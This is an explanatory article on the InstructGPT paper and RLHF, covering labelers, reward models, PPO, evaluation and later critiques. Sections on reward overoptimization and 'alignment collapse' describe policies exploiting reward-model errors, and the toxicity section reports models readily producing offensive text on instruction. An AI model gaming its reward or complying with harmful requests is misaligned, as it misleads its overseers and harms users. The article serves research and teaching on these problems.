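# The InstructGPT paper and training language models to follow instructions from human feedback

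## What the paper meant by aligning a model with its users

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI trained to follow written instructions, starting from GPT-3, its large language model of 2020. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors, known in the paper as labelers, wrote example answers and ranked answers that models had produced, and the team trained GPT-3 further on this material. People preferred the resulting models' answers to GPT-3's, even when the answers came from a model less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has since become one of the most common ways of turning a language model into an assistant.

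The team described its aim as "alignment", a word researchers had used in several competing senses. In this paper, an aligned model is one that acts as its user intends. Most later disputes about InstructGPT go back to this definition, because it leaves open what a model should do when a user intends harm, and because people other than the users judged what the users intended.

### Continuing text and following instructions

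GPT-3 is a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, most of it from the internet. It processes an instruction as the beginning of a document, and the most likely continuation may not be an answer. In one example from the paper, a French prompt asks for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied in French with three more writing assignments, including one for a story about a young man's adventure in a distant age, as a page of writing exercises might. InstructGPT, at the same size of 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), began the story. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompt to show this contrast but did not pick among the outputs, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it was.

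GPT-3 could write stories, but getting it to do so was difficult. Experienced users worked around this by writing prompts as unfinished documents. A typical prompt was "Baby name ideas for a boy: 1. Alfred 2. Theo 3.", which is most obviously continued with more names. Jan Leike, who co-led the project, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might bring up gravity, relativity and the Big Bang because it predicts text that fits the pattern of some random web page.

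The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the base model further on a much smaller dataset to change how it behaves. In the simplest form, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more probable. This is hard to apply to language because nobody can write down a formula for a good story. RLHF therefore bases the reward on human judgments. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward.

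Paul Christiano and colleagues developed the approach in 2017 for Atari games and simple simulated robots. A person watched two short clips of the system's behavior and picked the better one. By 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had applied it to summaries, again with people choosing between outputs. InstructGPT used nearly the same procedure on the far wider range of tasks that OpenAI's customers submitted. Summarization made up 4.2% of those customer prompts, and open-ended writing made up 45.6%.

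Customers had the models well before the paper came out. An early version, trained only to imitate examples, entered beta testing in January 2021 on OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send prompts to its models. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the API's default and called this the first application of the company's alignment research to a product. The deployed versions used the same human data as the paper's models but a slightly different training method. The paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, followed on 4 March 2022.

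### Intentions, and what stood in for them

Ouyang and colleagues wanted models to act on both the explicit intentions users write down, such as a request for a two-paragraph summary, and implicit ones, such as wanting an answer that is true and not toxic. So that people could judge whether a model did this, the team borrowed a standard that Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed in 2021. A model should be helpful, meaning it helps users do what they set out to do; honest, meaning it does not make things up or mislead; and harmless, meaning it does not hurt people or damage the environment.

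Intention is one of several things a model might be aligned with. The paper takes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel a 2020 list that also includes instructions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. These can easily differ. Suppose someone types "give me a plan to lose ten kilos by next month". The instruction is the literal request, which any plan that achieves the weight loss in time would satisfy. The intention is what the person meant, perhaps to lose the weight without falling ill. Their revealed preferences are what their behavior shows, such as a habit of opening the harshest diet on offer. Their ideal preferences are what they would want after learning the medical facts and thinking it over. Their interests are what is actually good for them, whether they agree or not. Values concern what is right, and may involve people other than the user.

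Of the options on this list, InstructGPT's guidelines for labelers favor intention over instruction. They call for answers to the question a user meant to ask, "even if they mis-asked it". Labelers did not have to work out what would be best for the user over a lifetime. Ouyang and colleagues say they chose inferred intention for simplicity. Gabriel argued for a more ambitious goal, fair principles that people with very different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection.

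Labelers had to infer what a user wanted from the prompt, without seeing the application it came from. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that their inferences could differ from the user's real intention. The model therefore learned from choices that third parties made based on what they thought users probably meant.

The team also needed a substitute for honesty. A statement is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, and they had no way to read beliefs out of a network they call "a big black box". They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether a model's statements about the world are correct, using a benchmark of common misconceptions and a count of invented details in tasks where the answer should draw only on the supplied text. A model can have either property without the other. One that repeats a falsehood it learned from the internet may be honest but wrong, and one that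 says something true while representing it internally as false would pass a truthfulness test despite being dishonest.

To measure harm, labelers at first marked whether an output was "potentially harmful". The team dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the text would be used. A toxic paragraph is harmful in a customer chatbot but may be useful for training a toxicity filter. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether an output would be inappropriate from a customer assistant or denigrated a protected group. A later position paper, *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, urges researchers to distinguish the high-level ideal of alignment from the proxies they measure. InstructGPT is a good example of why, since the paper is open about each proxy it substitutes, but a reader who sees only the word "aligned" won't know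 about them.

### A user who asks for harm

When a user's intention is harmful, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and Ouyang and colleagues ranked them differently in training and evaluation. Labelers producing training data put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, since, the team wrote, "this is what we really care about". The team said the rankings differed because teaching a model to refuse involves hard design decisions. Different applications tolerate different risks, and a model that learns to refuse may start turning down innocent requests. They left that problem to future work.

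The resulting model generally followed instructions. The clearest evidence comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for models to complete. An automatic classifier, the Perspective API, gives each completion a toxicity score. The researchers ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language".

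| Instruction | GPT-3 (175B) | InstructGPT (175B) |
|---|---|---|
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, the two models are about equally toxic. Labelers who rated a sample of completions by hand found the same, and also confirmed that InstructGPT is less toxic under the respectful instruction. Training seems to have made the model's toxicity more responsive to instructions, rather than giving it a general tendency to avoid toxic language. GPT-3's score differs by 0.054 between its most and least toxic settings, while InstructGPT's differs by 0.204, nearly four times as much, and most of that change is toward greater toxicity.

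The models' readiness to be offensive on request seems to have come from the reward used in reinforcement learning, which labelers had shaped by putting helpfulness first. Under the offensive instruction, a 175-billion-parameter version that had only imitated labelers' examples scored 0.256, slightly better than GPT-3, while a version that had gone through reinforcement learning scored 0.427. The paper calls this tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps the greatest limitation of its models. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that training models to follow instructions may make them easier to misuse, and described reliable refusal as an open problem. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published by Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic in April 2022, used the same family of methods with harmlessness as a training goal from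 the start.

Social bias did not improve either. The researchers measured it with two sets of paired sentences that differ in one detail, for example a mechanic who calls a customer to say that "he" or that "she" has finished the repair. They computed the probability the model gave each version, scaled the two probabilities to add up to 1, and took the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, counting higher entropy as lower bias. For a pair, H reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both versions are equally probable and falls toward 0 as the probability of one version approaches 1. A split of 79% to 21% gives about 0.74 bits.

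On Winogender, a dataset of gendered sentence pairs, GPT-3 averaged 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. On CrowS-Pairs, which covers stereotypes more broadly, they scored 0.410 and 0.413. Telling InstructGPT to be respectful lowered its scores to 0.696 and 0.243, where lower scores indicate more bias. The InstructGPT paper interprets this as instructed models becoming more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices are stereotypes. That points to a weakness in the measure, since a model that always firmly preferred the anti-stereotypical sentence would also score as heavily biased. The results support the claim that the training did not reduce bias, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the respectful instruction increased it.

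### Whose intentions

Ouyang and colleagues devote a section to the question "Who are we aligning to?" and identify four influences on the training data. The labelers wrote the examples and made the rankings. The researchers wrote the labelers' guidelines and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts used for ranking and for reinforcement learning, so the models were trained on what customers chose to ask. This may differ from what the customers' own users would want, since a business may prefer a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. The customers were also an unusual sample, because for most of the project they came off a waitlist that had begun with OpenAI's employees, which tilted the group toward the company's own networks.

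The researchers also influenced the results through their choice of labelers. OpenAI found candidates through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and used a screening test to select careful people who would notice harm to others. The researchers measured how often candidates agreed with them on which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better, with a rough cutoff at 75% agreement. They also graded candidates' answers to delicate prompts. Because the company could not hire by demographic group for legal reasons, they asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to judge. As a side effect of this screening, the labelers already shared some of the researchers' preferences.

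Of the nineteen labelers who answered an anonymous demographic survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, or about four, four and three people. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The paper describes the labelers as living mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia. The Bangladeshi share seems slightly at odds with this, since Bangladesh is in South Asia, but nationality and residence can differ and the survey is too small to tell. More than 96% of the training data was in English.

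Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is respectable for such varied work and close to the rate at which OpenAI's researchers had agreed among themselves on summaries. But to save money, the team had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so for those the dataset doesn't show where a second labeler would have disagreed. At a 73% agreement rate, that would have happened in roughly a quarter of cases.

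How much this matters depends on whether disagreement reflects real preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) holds that it does. RLHF averages people's preferences and treats the remainder as noise, so someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them in none of these. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suspect that much disagreement does not reflect real preferences, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from the way a question is worded. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The first view calls for giving dissenters more weight, and the second for leaving some of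 them out. Single judgments cannot distinguish the two cases, but asking the same labelers the same question twice would help.

Outside researchers have studied the question by asking finished models for their opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared each model's spread of answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Their measure accounts for the order of the answers, so "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". Models tuned on human feedback matched the American public less well than base models did, and had shifted toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of OpenAI's later models gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) summarizes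 the study as finding that the opinions of OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of people who resembled the annotators demographically. However, the polls covered only people in the United States, so the study compared the models with Americans who share the labelers' age or education. The views of Filipino or Bangladeshi labelers on these topics remain unknown.

It is tempting to conclude that labelers' politics flow straight into the model, but the mechanism is less obvious than that. Only about 1% of the prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data asked for a moral judgment, and under 8% asked for opinionated content. Later experiments on other models suggest several routes by which values could get in:

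- The written examples may count for more than the rankings. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through training and found that imitation of example answers mostly set their stances, often very early. One small model became markedly more neutral on immigration within the first tenth of that stage when it learned from one dataset, and more supportive when it learned from another. Later preference training changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets take nearly the same positions.
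- Training can exaggerate a majority. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, mixed the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in known proportions. On questions that the training covered, the models leaned further toward the larger group than the data did. Letting a model reason before it answered removed most of the excess. None of the five training sequences used InstructGPT's own reinforcement learning algorithm.
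- Some of the slant predates any labeler. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in the values of reward models, the models that stand in for human judges, back to the base models underneath. The differences persisted when the researchers trained reward models themselves and controlled for the source and quantity of the data.

The direction of the slant also varies. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models on a subset of the same polls and found that they best matched the views of people from the American South with little formal education, close to the reverse of the 2023 result. These were reward models rather than chatbots, and none was InstructGPT's, but the finding is evidence against a general rule that RLHF pulls models toward educated liberals. The seven models did tend to favor the same groups over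 others, which matters because a model trained with a reward model learns from which answers score higher, not from the absolute scores.

Ouyang and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They set out to show that the technique can align a model to a specific group of people for a specific application, and they explicitly do not claim that they, their labelers or their customers are the right group. They add that no system could suit everyone's preferences at once. Their claim about the technique still holds up after the later findings. It is less reassuring about the product, because the same labelers' judgments shaped the default models for all of OpenAI's API customers.

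The InstructGPT paper suggests one way forward is a model that can adopt the preferences of different groups on request. The evidence so far is discouraging. Santurkar and colleagues found that prompting a model to answer as a member of a given group brought only modest improvement, and Elle found no sign that prompts could steer reward models away from their biases. Another option is to change who judges the responses. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests sortition, the selection of a representative panel by lot, on a pool of raters whose demographics are recorded.

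Developers have begun to publish the kind of guidance that OpenAI's researchers gave labelers in documents and a chat room. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out whose instructions take priority when a developer and a user disagree, and which requests a model should decline no matter who makes them. Outsiders can now read and dispute these choices, though the companies still make them.

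## How human rankings became a training signal

Ouyang and colleagues carried out RLHF in three steps. They trained GPT-3 on the labelers' example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained a reward model on the rankings, and finally used its scores for reinforcement learning. Each step had its own set of training prompts:

| Step | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers supplied |
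|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

### Imitating written answers

Labelers wrote most of the SFT prompts because GPT-3's customers rarely typed plain instructions. Some labelers invented single tasks. Others wrote an instruction with several solved cases, such as tweets marked positive or negative, and the researchers made several training items from each by varying which cases appeared in the prompt. These 11,295 prompts therefore contain fewer than 11,295 distinct tasks. Half of the answers to labeler-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter. Once the beta version was available, customers began sending it instructions, which made up most of the prompts for the later steps.

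Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The validation loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to example answers it did not train on, began to rise after one epoch. That is normally a reason to stop, but human ratings and reward model scores kept improving with more epochs, so the researchers continued training and used the reward model scores to choose the final SFT models. A likely explanation is that the loss penalizes any departure from one labeler's exact wording, while a person reading the answer only cares whether it is good.

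### Turning rankings into scores

The reward model is a version of GPT-3 whose last layer outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. Its training data is pairs of answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 answers yield 6 pairs and 9 answers yield 36. Ranking was a quick way to collect comparisons. The team dropped pairs that a labeler had marked as ties.

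For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a less preferred answer y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler would prefer the first answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. With the scores reversed, the predicted chance falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training changes the network's parameters to reduce the average loss, and confident mistakes cost the most.

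The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. The researchers fixed the scale's zero point by shifting all scores until the labelers' example answers averaged 0. A ranking records which answer is better but not by how much, so a large gap between two scores means that the labelers' choice is easy to predict. If nearly every labeler slightly prefers one answer, it can score far above the other.

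All the pairs from one prompt have to go into the same batch, the group of examples used for one update of the network. When the researchers shuffled pairs from different prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data: it learned peculiarities of the training answers and did worse on new ones. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so shuffling can produce eight updates on the same text. Keeping the pairs together also saves computation, because the network scores each of the nine answers once and reuses the scores for all 36 pairs.

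In a test that excluded some labelers from training, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the preferences of the labelers they had learned from. Labelers agreed with one another about as often, so the models probably could not have scored much higher.

The team used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train all three policies, which had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. (A policy is the language model that reinforcement learning trains.) A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, and using it would have required much more compute during reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward model led to equally good policies. Using the same reward model also made the policies easier to compare, because they all learned from the same scores.

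### Reinforcement learning against the scores

In the last step, the policy answers a customer's prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, about eight per prompt, and no person looked at the answers.

The algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the policy's reward in small steps. It needs another network, the value function, which estimates the final reward from a partly written answer. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable if the reward is higher than the estimate and less probable if it is lower. To keep a few lucky answers from changing the policy too much, PPO stops rewarding changes once a token's probability has moved more than 20% from its value when the policy wrote the answer.

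Ouyang and colleagues trained the main InstructGPT models to maximize this objective:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(z) ]

The first average, E, runs over customers' prompts x and the policy's answers y. r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y|x) is the same probability under the model from which the policy started. That model was a separate SFT model, trained for two epochs on example answers with 10% original GPT-3 training data mixed in.

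The term with β is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the policy's answers become less probable under the starting model. Suppose the policy writes a 100-token answer and gives every token 1.2 times the probability that the starting model gave it. The logarithm of the ratio is 100 × log 1.2, or about 18.2. The team set β to 0.02, so the penalty is 0.36, and an answer that scored 1.5 would receive a net reward of 1.14. Under the reward model, a gap of 0.36 between two answers means labelers would choose the better one about 59% of the time. Moving this far from the starting model increases the net reward only if it raises the score by more than 0.36.

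The last term averages over passages z from GPT-3's original training data and rewards the policy for still predicting them well. The researchers added it to limit drops in performance on standard benchmarks. They set γ to 27.8 and used eight such passages for every answer the policy wrote. They call this version PPO-ptx, and setting γ to 0 gives ordinary PPO.

The KL penalty mattered even with the original data mixed in. When the researchers varied β, labelers gave the best ratings to models trained with values between about 0.01 and 0.02, and poor ratings to those trained with 0 and 2. With β at 0, no penalty keeps the policy near the starting model, while at 2 the penalty in the example would be 36, which is larger than any plausible gain in score.

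### When the score stops tracking quality

Without that restraint, reward overoptimization can occur. The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, and it scores some answers too high. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether they are good or just overrated. As training continues, the policy increasingly exploits these errors, so its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls.

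Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's own 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the labelers. It ranked pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its choices. They then optimized policies against a proxy and checked the results with the original. The original's score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score continued upward. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the original's score:

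- for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b log d)
- for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, R = d(a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and how much data it was trained on. Under the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

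The fall in true quality suggests that the proxy makes larger or more systematic mistakes on the kinds of answers that optimization finds. Random error alone wouldn't explain it. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimization would select partly for noise, but true quality would still rise. Bigger proxies and more data reduced the problem. A larger policy didn't make it worse, at least between 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which is mildly reassuring about InstructGPT's use of one reward model for policies of every size.

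In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. This is compatible with InstructGPT's poor ratings at β = 0, since a policy trained without the penalty may have passed its peak by the end of a fixed-length run. However, the researchers warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

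How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Comparisons only help to identify good answers among those compared, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with more draws. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the useful KL divergence but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula fitted the results well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model was again used in place of people.

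Another approach is to collect fresh comparisons on the trained policy's own answers, retrain the reward model and repeat. The InstructGPT paper describes this loop, though most of its comparisons came from SFT models. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, report that leading developers have moved to such repeated training, and show how it can lead to what they call "alignment collapse". The policy's answers determine what the next reward model learns from, but PPO treats the reward model as fixed. When the policy produces answers that the reward model overrates, PPO makes those answers more frequent, and retraining the reward model on them can reinforce the error instead of correcting it.

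Their remedy estimates how each answer would change the next reward model and adds a penalty to account for that influence. It prevented collapse in small simulations and with a Llama model of about a billion parameters. The proof assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution, which is generally untrue of large neural networks. In the small-scale tests, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. The work identifies a real mechanism but doesn't establish how often it affects large commercial models.

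### The models customers used

OpenAI also gave the InstructGPT name to models trained without PPO. Its API offered text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as InstructGPT models, but OpenAI had trained them with FeedME, its name for supervised fine-tuning on labelers' example answers and on model-written answers that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. FeedME trains a model to imitate good answers from a fixed collection, whereas PPO also learns from bad answers and keeps generating new answers as the policy changes. OpenAI did use PPO for the later text-davinci-003. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quoted Scale AI, one of OpenAI's sources of labelers, calling text-davinci-003 "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model".

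Many people had assumed that the earlier models were RLHF models too. For months, one researcher attributed text-davinci-002's unwarranted confidence in very specific answers to RLHF, then retracted the explanation in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. The retraction may need qualifying because, according to a comment on that post, Jan Leike said the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those were RLHF models, FeedME could have reproduced their behavior.

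OpenAI's January 2022 announcement was misleading about how its deployed models were trained. The main text called them InstructGPT and named RLHF as InstructGPT's core technique, but they were trained without reinforcement learning. A footnote said that the API versions used a "similar but slightly different" method, which a future publication would describe, but nothing in it suggested that reinforcement learning had been left out. Critics later accused OpenAI of lying about its research for much of 2022, while its defenders reply that the company never explicitly equated the API models with those in the paper. The footnote makes the charge of lying hard to sustain. Because of the difference in training, the paper's results for PPO models don't automatically apply to what customers were using, though the practical difference may have been small. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact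 of RLHF research*, one participant cited direct comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 had a real but modest advantage over 002.

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling model to InstructGPT" and said it had used the same methods with slightly different data collection. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogues. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI ran several rounds of reward modeling and PPO, starting from a model in the newer GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT was often too wordy, which it attributed to overoptimization and to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough.

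### What has replaced parts of the recipe

PPO is cumbersome. It can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value function. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the first two. It trains the policy directly on pairs of answers with the loss

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

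where π_ref is the starting model. This is InstructGPT's reward-model loss with the score replaced by β times the log ratio from the KL penalty. The policy in effect serves as its own reward model. Removing the separate reward model doesn't remove overoptimization, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also describes how these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, change with distance from the starting model.

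Other researchers kept reinforcement learning but simplified it. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that PPO's safeguards suit policies that start from scratch, while a language model after SFT is already good and changes slowly. In their runs, PPO's limit on step size took effect less than 5% of the time. REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE, did better than both PPO and DPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average of the others, so it needs no value function. If four answers receive rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the first reward is 0.67 above the average of the other three, so training makes that answer more probable.

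Developers have also used language models to make some of the comparisons that provide the reward, a method called AI feedback. Anthropic's constitutional AI, from December 2022, had a model choose between answers according to written principles. AI comparisons are much cheaper than human ones, but a reward model trained on them can still contain errors that a policy can exploit.

For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result by comparing a final answer with the known solution or running tests on code. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025, largely on rewards from such checks, using an algorithm that, like RLOO, compares several answers to the same prompt. OpenAI's ChatGPT post had listed the lack of any "source of truth" during reinforcement learning as one reason the chatbot made things up. Automatic checks provide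 one for some tasks, but there is no such test for a good story or a tactful email, so learned preferences remain in use. Aouad and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that this stage of training typically still involves learning a model of what users prefer, either explicitly or, as in DPO, implicitly.

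## What the labelers' preferences showed and what they missed

To find out whether the training had worked, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers compare the models' answers on a test set of about 3,200 prompts, all from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. They measured each model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred its answer to that of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. They chose that model as the baseline because its quality was near the middle of the range.

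Labelers liked GPT-3's outputs least. GPT-3 did considerably better with a few-shot prompt, which puts some solved examples before the user's request. SFT did better still, and PPO did best. Mixing GPT-3's original training data into PPO training made little difference to labelers' preferences.

### A small model against a large one

The best-known result is that labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In the chart behind this result, the smaller model has a higher win rate against the SFT model than GPT-3 does, even when GPT-3 has a few-shot prompt. This result is for requests from OpenAI's customers, more than half of which asked for open-ended writing or ideas.

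The labelers' preference for the small InstructGPT model over the much larger GPT-3 doesn't mean that the small model knew more. OpenAI described the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out with prompts. Labelers will prefer a small model that attempts a task to a large one that responds to the request with more requests. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that improving the alignment of existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution".

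Labelers also compared the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT directly with other models of the same size:

| Alternative | Labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (± 3) |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78% (± 4) |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79% (± 4) |
| SFT | 73% (± 2) |

Two authors each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for a good few-shot prompt, and the paper used the one that led to the highest reward model scores. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time without this prompt and 71% of the time with it. In the formula that the reward model uses to turn score differences into probabilities, those rates correspond to differences of 1.73 and 0.90, so a skilled user could have had roughly half of InstructGPT's measured advantage by spending an hour on the prompt.

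FLAN and T0 are collections of standard research tasks, such as classifying a review or answering a question about a passage, rewritten as instructions. The team trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, compared with some 13,000 for SFT. Labelers still preferred the SFT model to each of them in at least 70% of comparisons, so the paper understates the gap when it calls them "slightly worse" than SFT. Ouyang and colleagues explain that academic datasets favor tasks that a computer can score easily. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The comparison is mostly evidence for training on realistic requests. It is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning, since SFT used none and also beat both models.

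### Whose prompts and whose judgment

The test prompts favored InstructGPT. Customers had written them for its earlier versions, so most were instructions, which GPT-3 handles badly. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, many of them unfinished documents. The results barely changed, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. All the prompts came from the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, because it was easier to get users' consent there. The results therefore don't show how well the models would have worked in customers' finished products.

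The labelers who rated the models had also produced the training data, so a model could have learned the tastes of those 40 people. To check this, the team hired new labelers from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, and kept their work out of the training data. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73% for the original group.

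The team ran a similar check on the reward model. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was the test group once. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the other labelers with 69.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing with new labelers.

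These checks make it unlikely that InstructGPT merely matched the personal tastes of the labelers who trained it. They are much weaker evidence about people in general, because the held-out labelers came from the same two companies' pools and did the same kind of paid work. Also, no labeler was the user who had written the prompt. To address this, the guidelines had labelers ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", but they still marked the intent as unclear on about 8% of the test prompts. When they misread a request, they could prefer an output that answered the wrong question.

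### Truthfulness

Some tasks restrict the model to a supplied text, as when a user asks for a summary of an article. On these, labelers found invented content in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. This is a large improvement, but much of it seems to come from imitation. In its January announcement, OpenAI reported rates of 41% for GPT-3, 17% for InstructGPT and just 8% for SFT. (The paper averages over model sizes, which may explain why its figure for InstructGPT is higher.)

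Reinforcement learning appears to have made the model invent information about twice as often as it did after SFT, yet labelers preferred the resulting model 73% of the time. These findings are compatible because only about 12% of test prompts were tasks of this kind. The SFT model may also have invented less because it wrote less. In the toxicity tests, Ouyang and colleagues suspected it of giving very short or degenerate answers. Still, a developer who looked only at win rates would have missed the increase.

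The paper describes InstructGPT's improvement on TruthfulQA differently in two places. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. According to the introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. The results section, which relies on human ratings, describes the improvement as "small but significant". The one exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size, even though labelers preferred it to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger.

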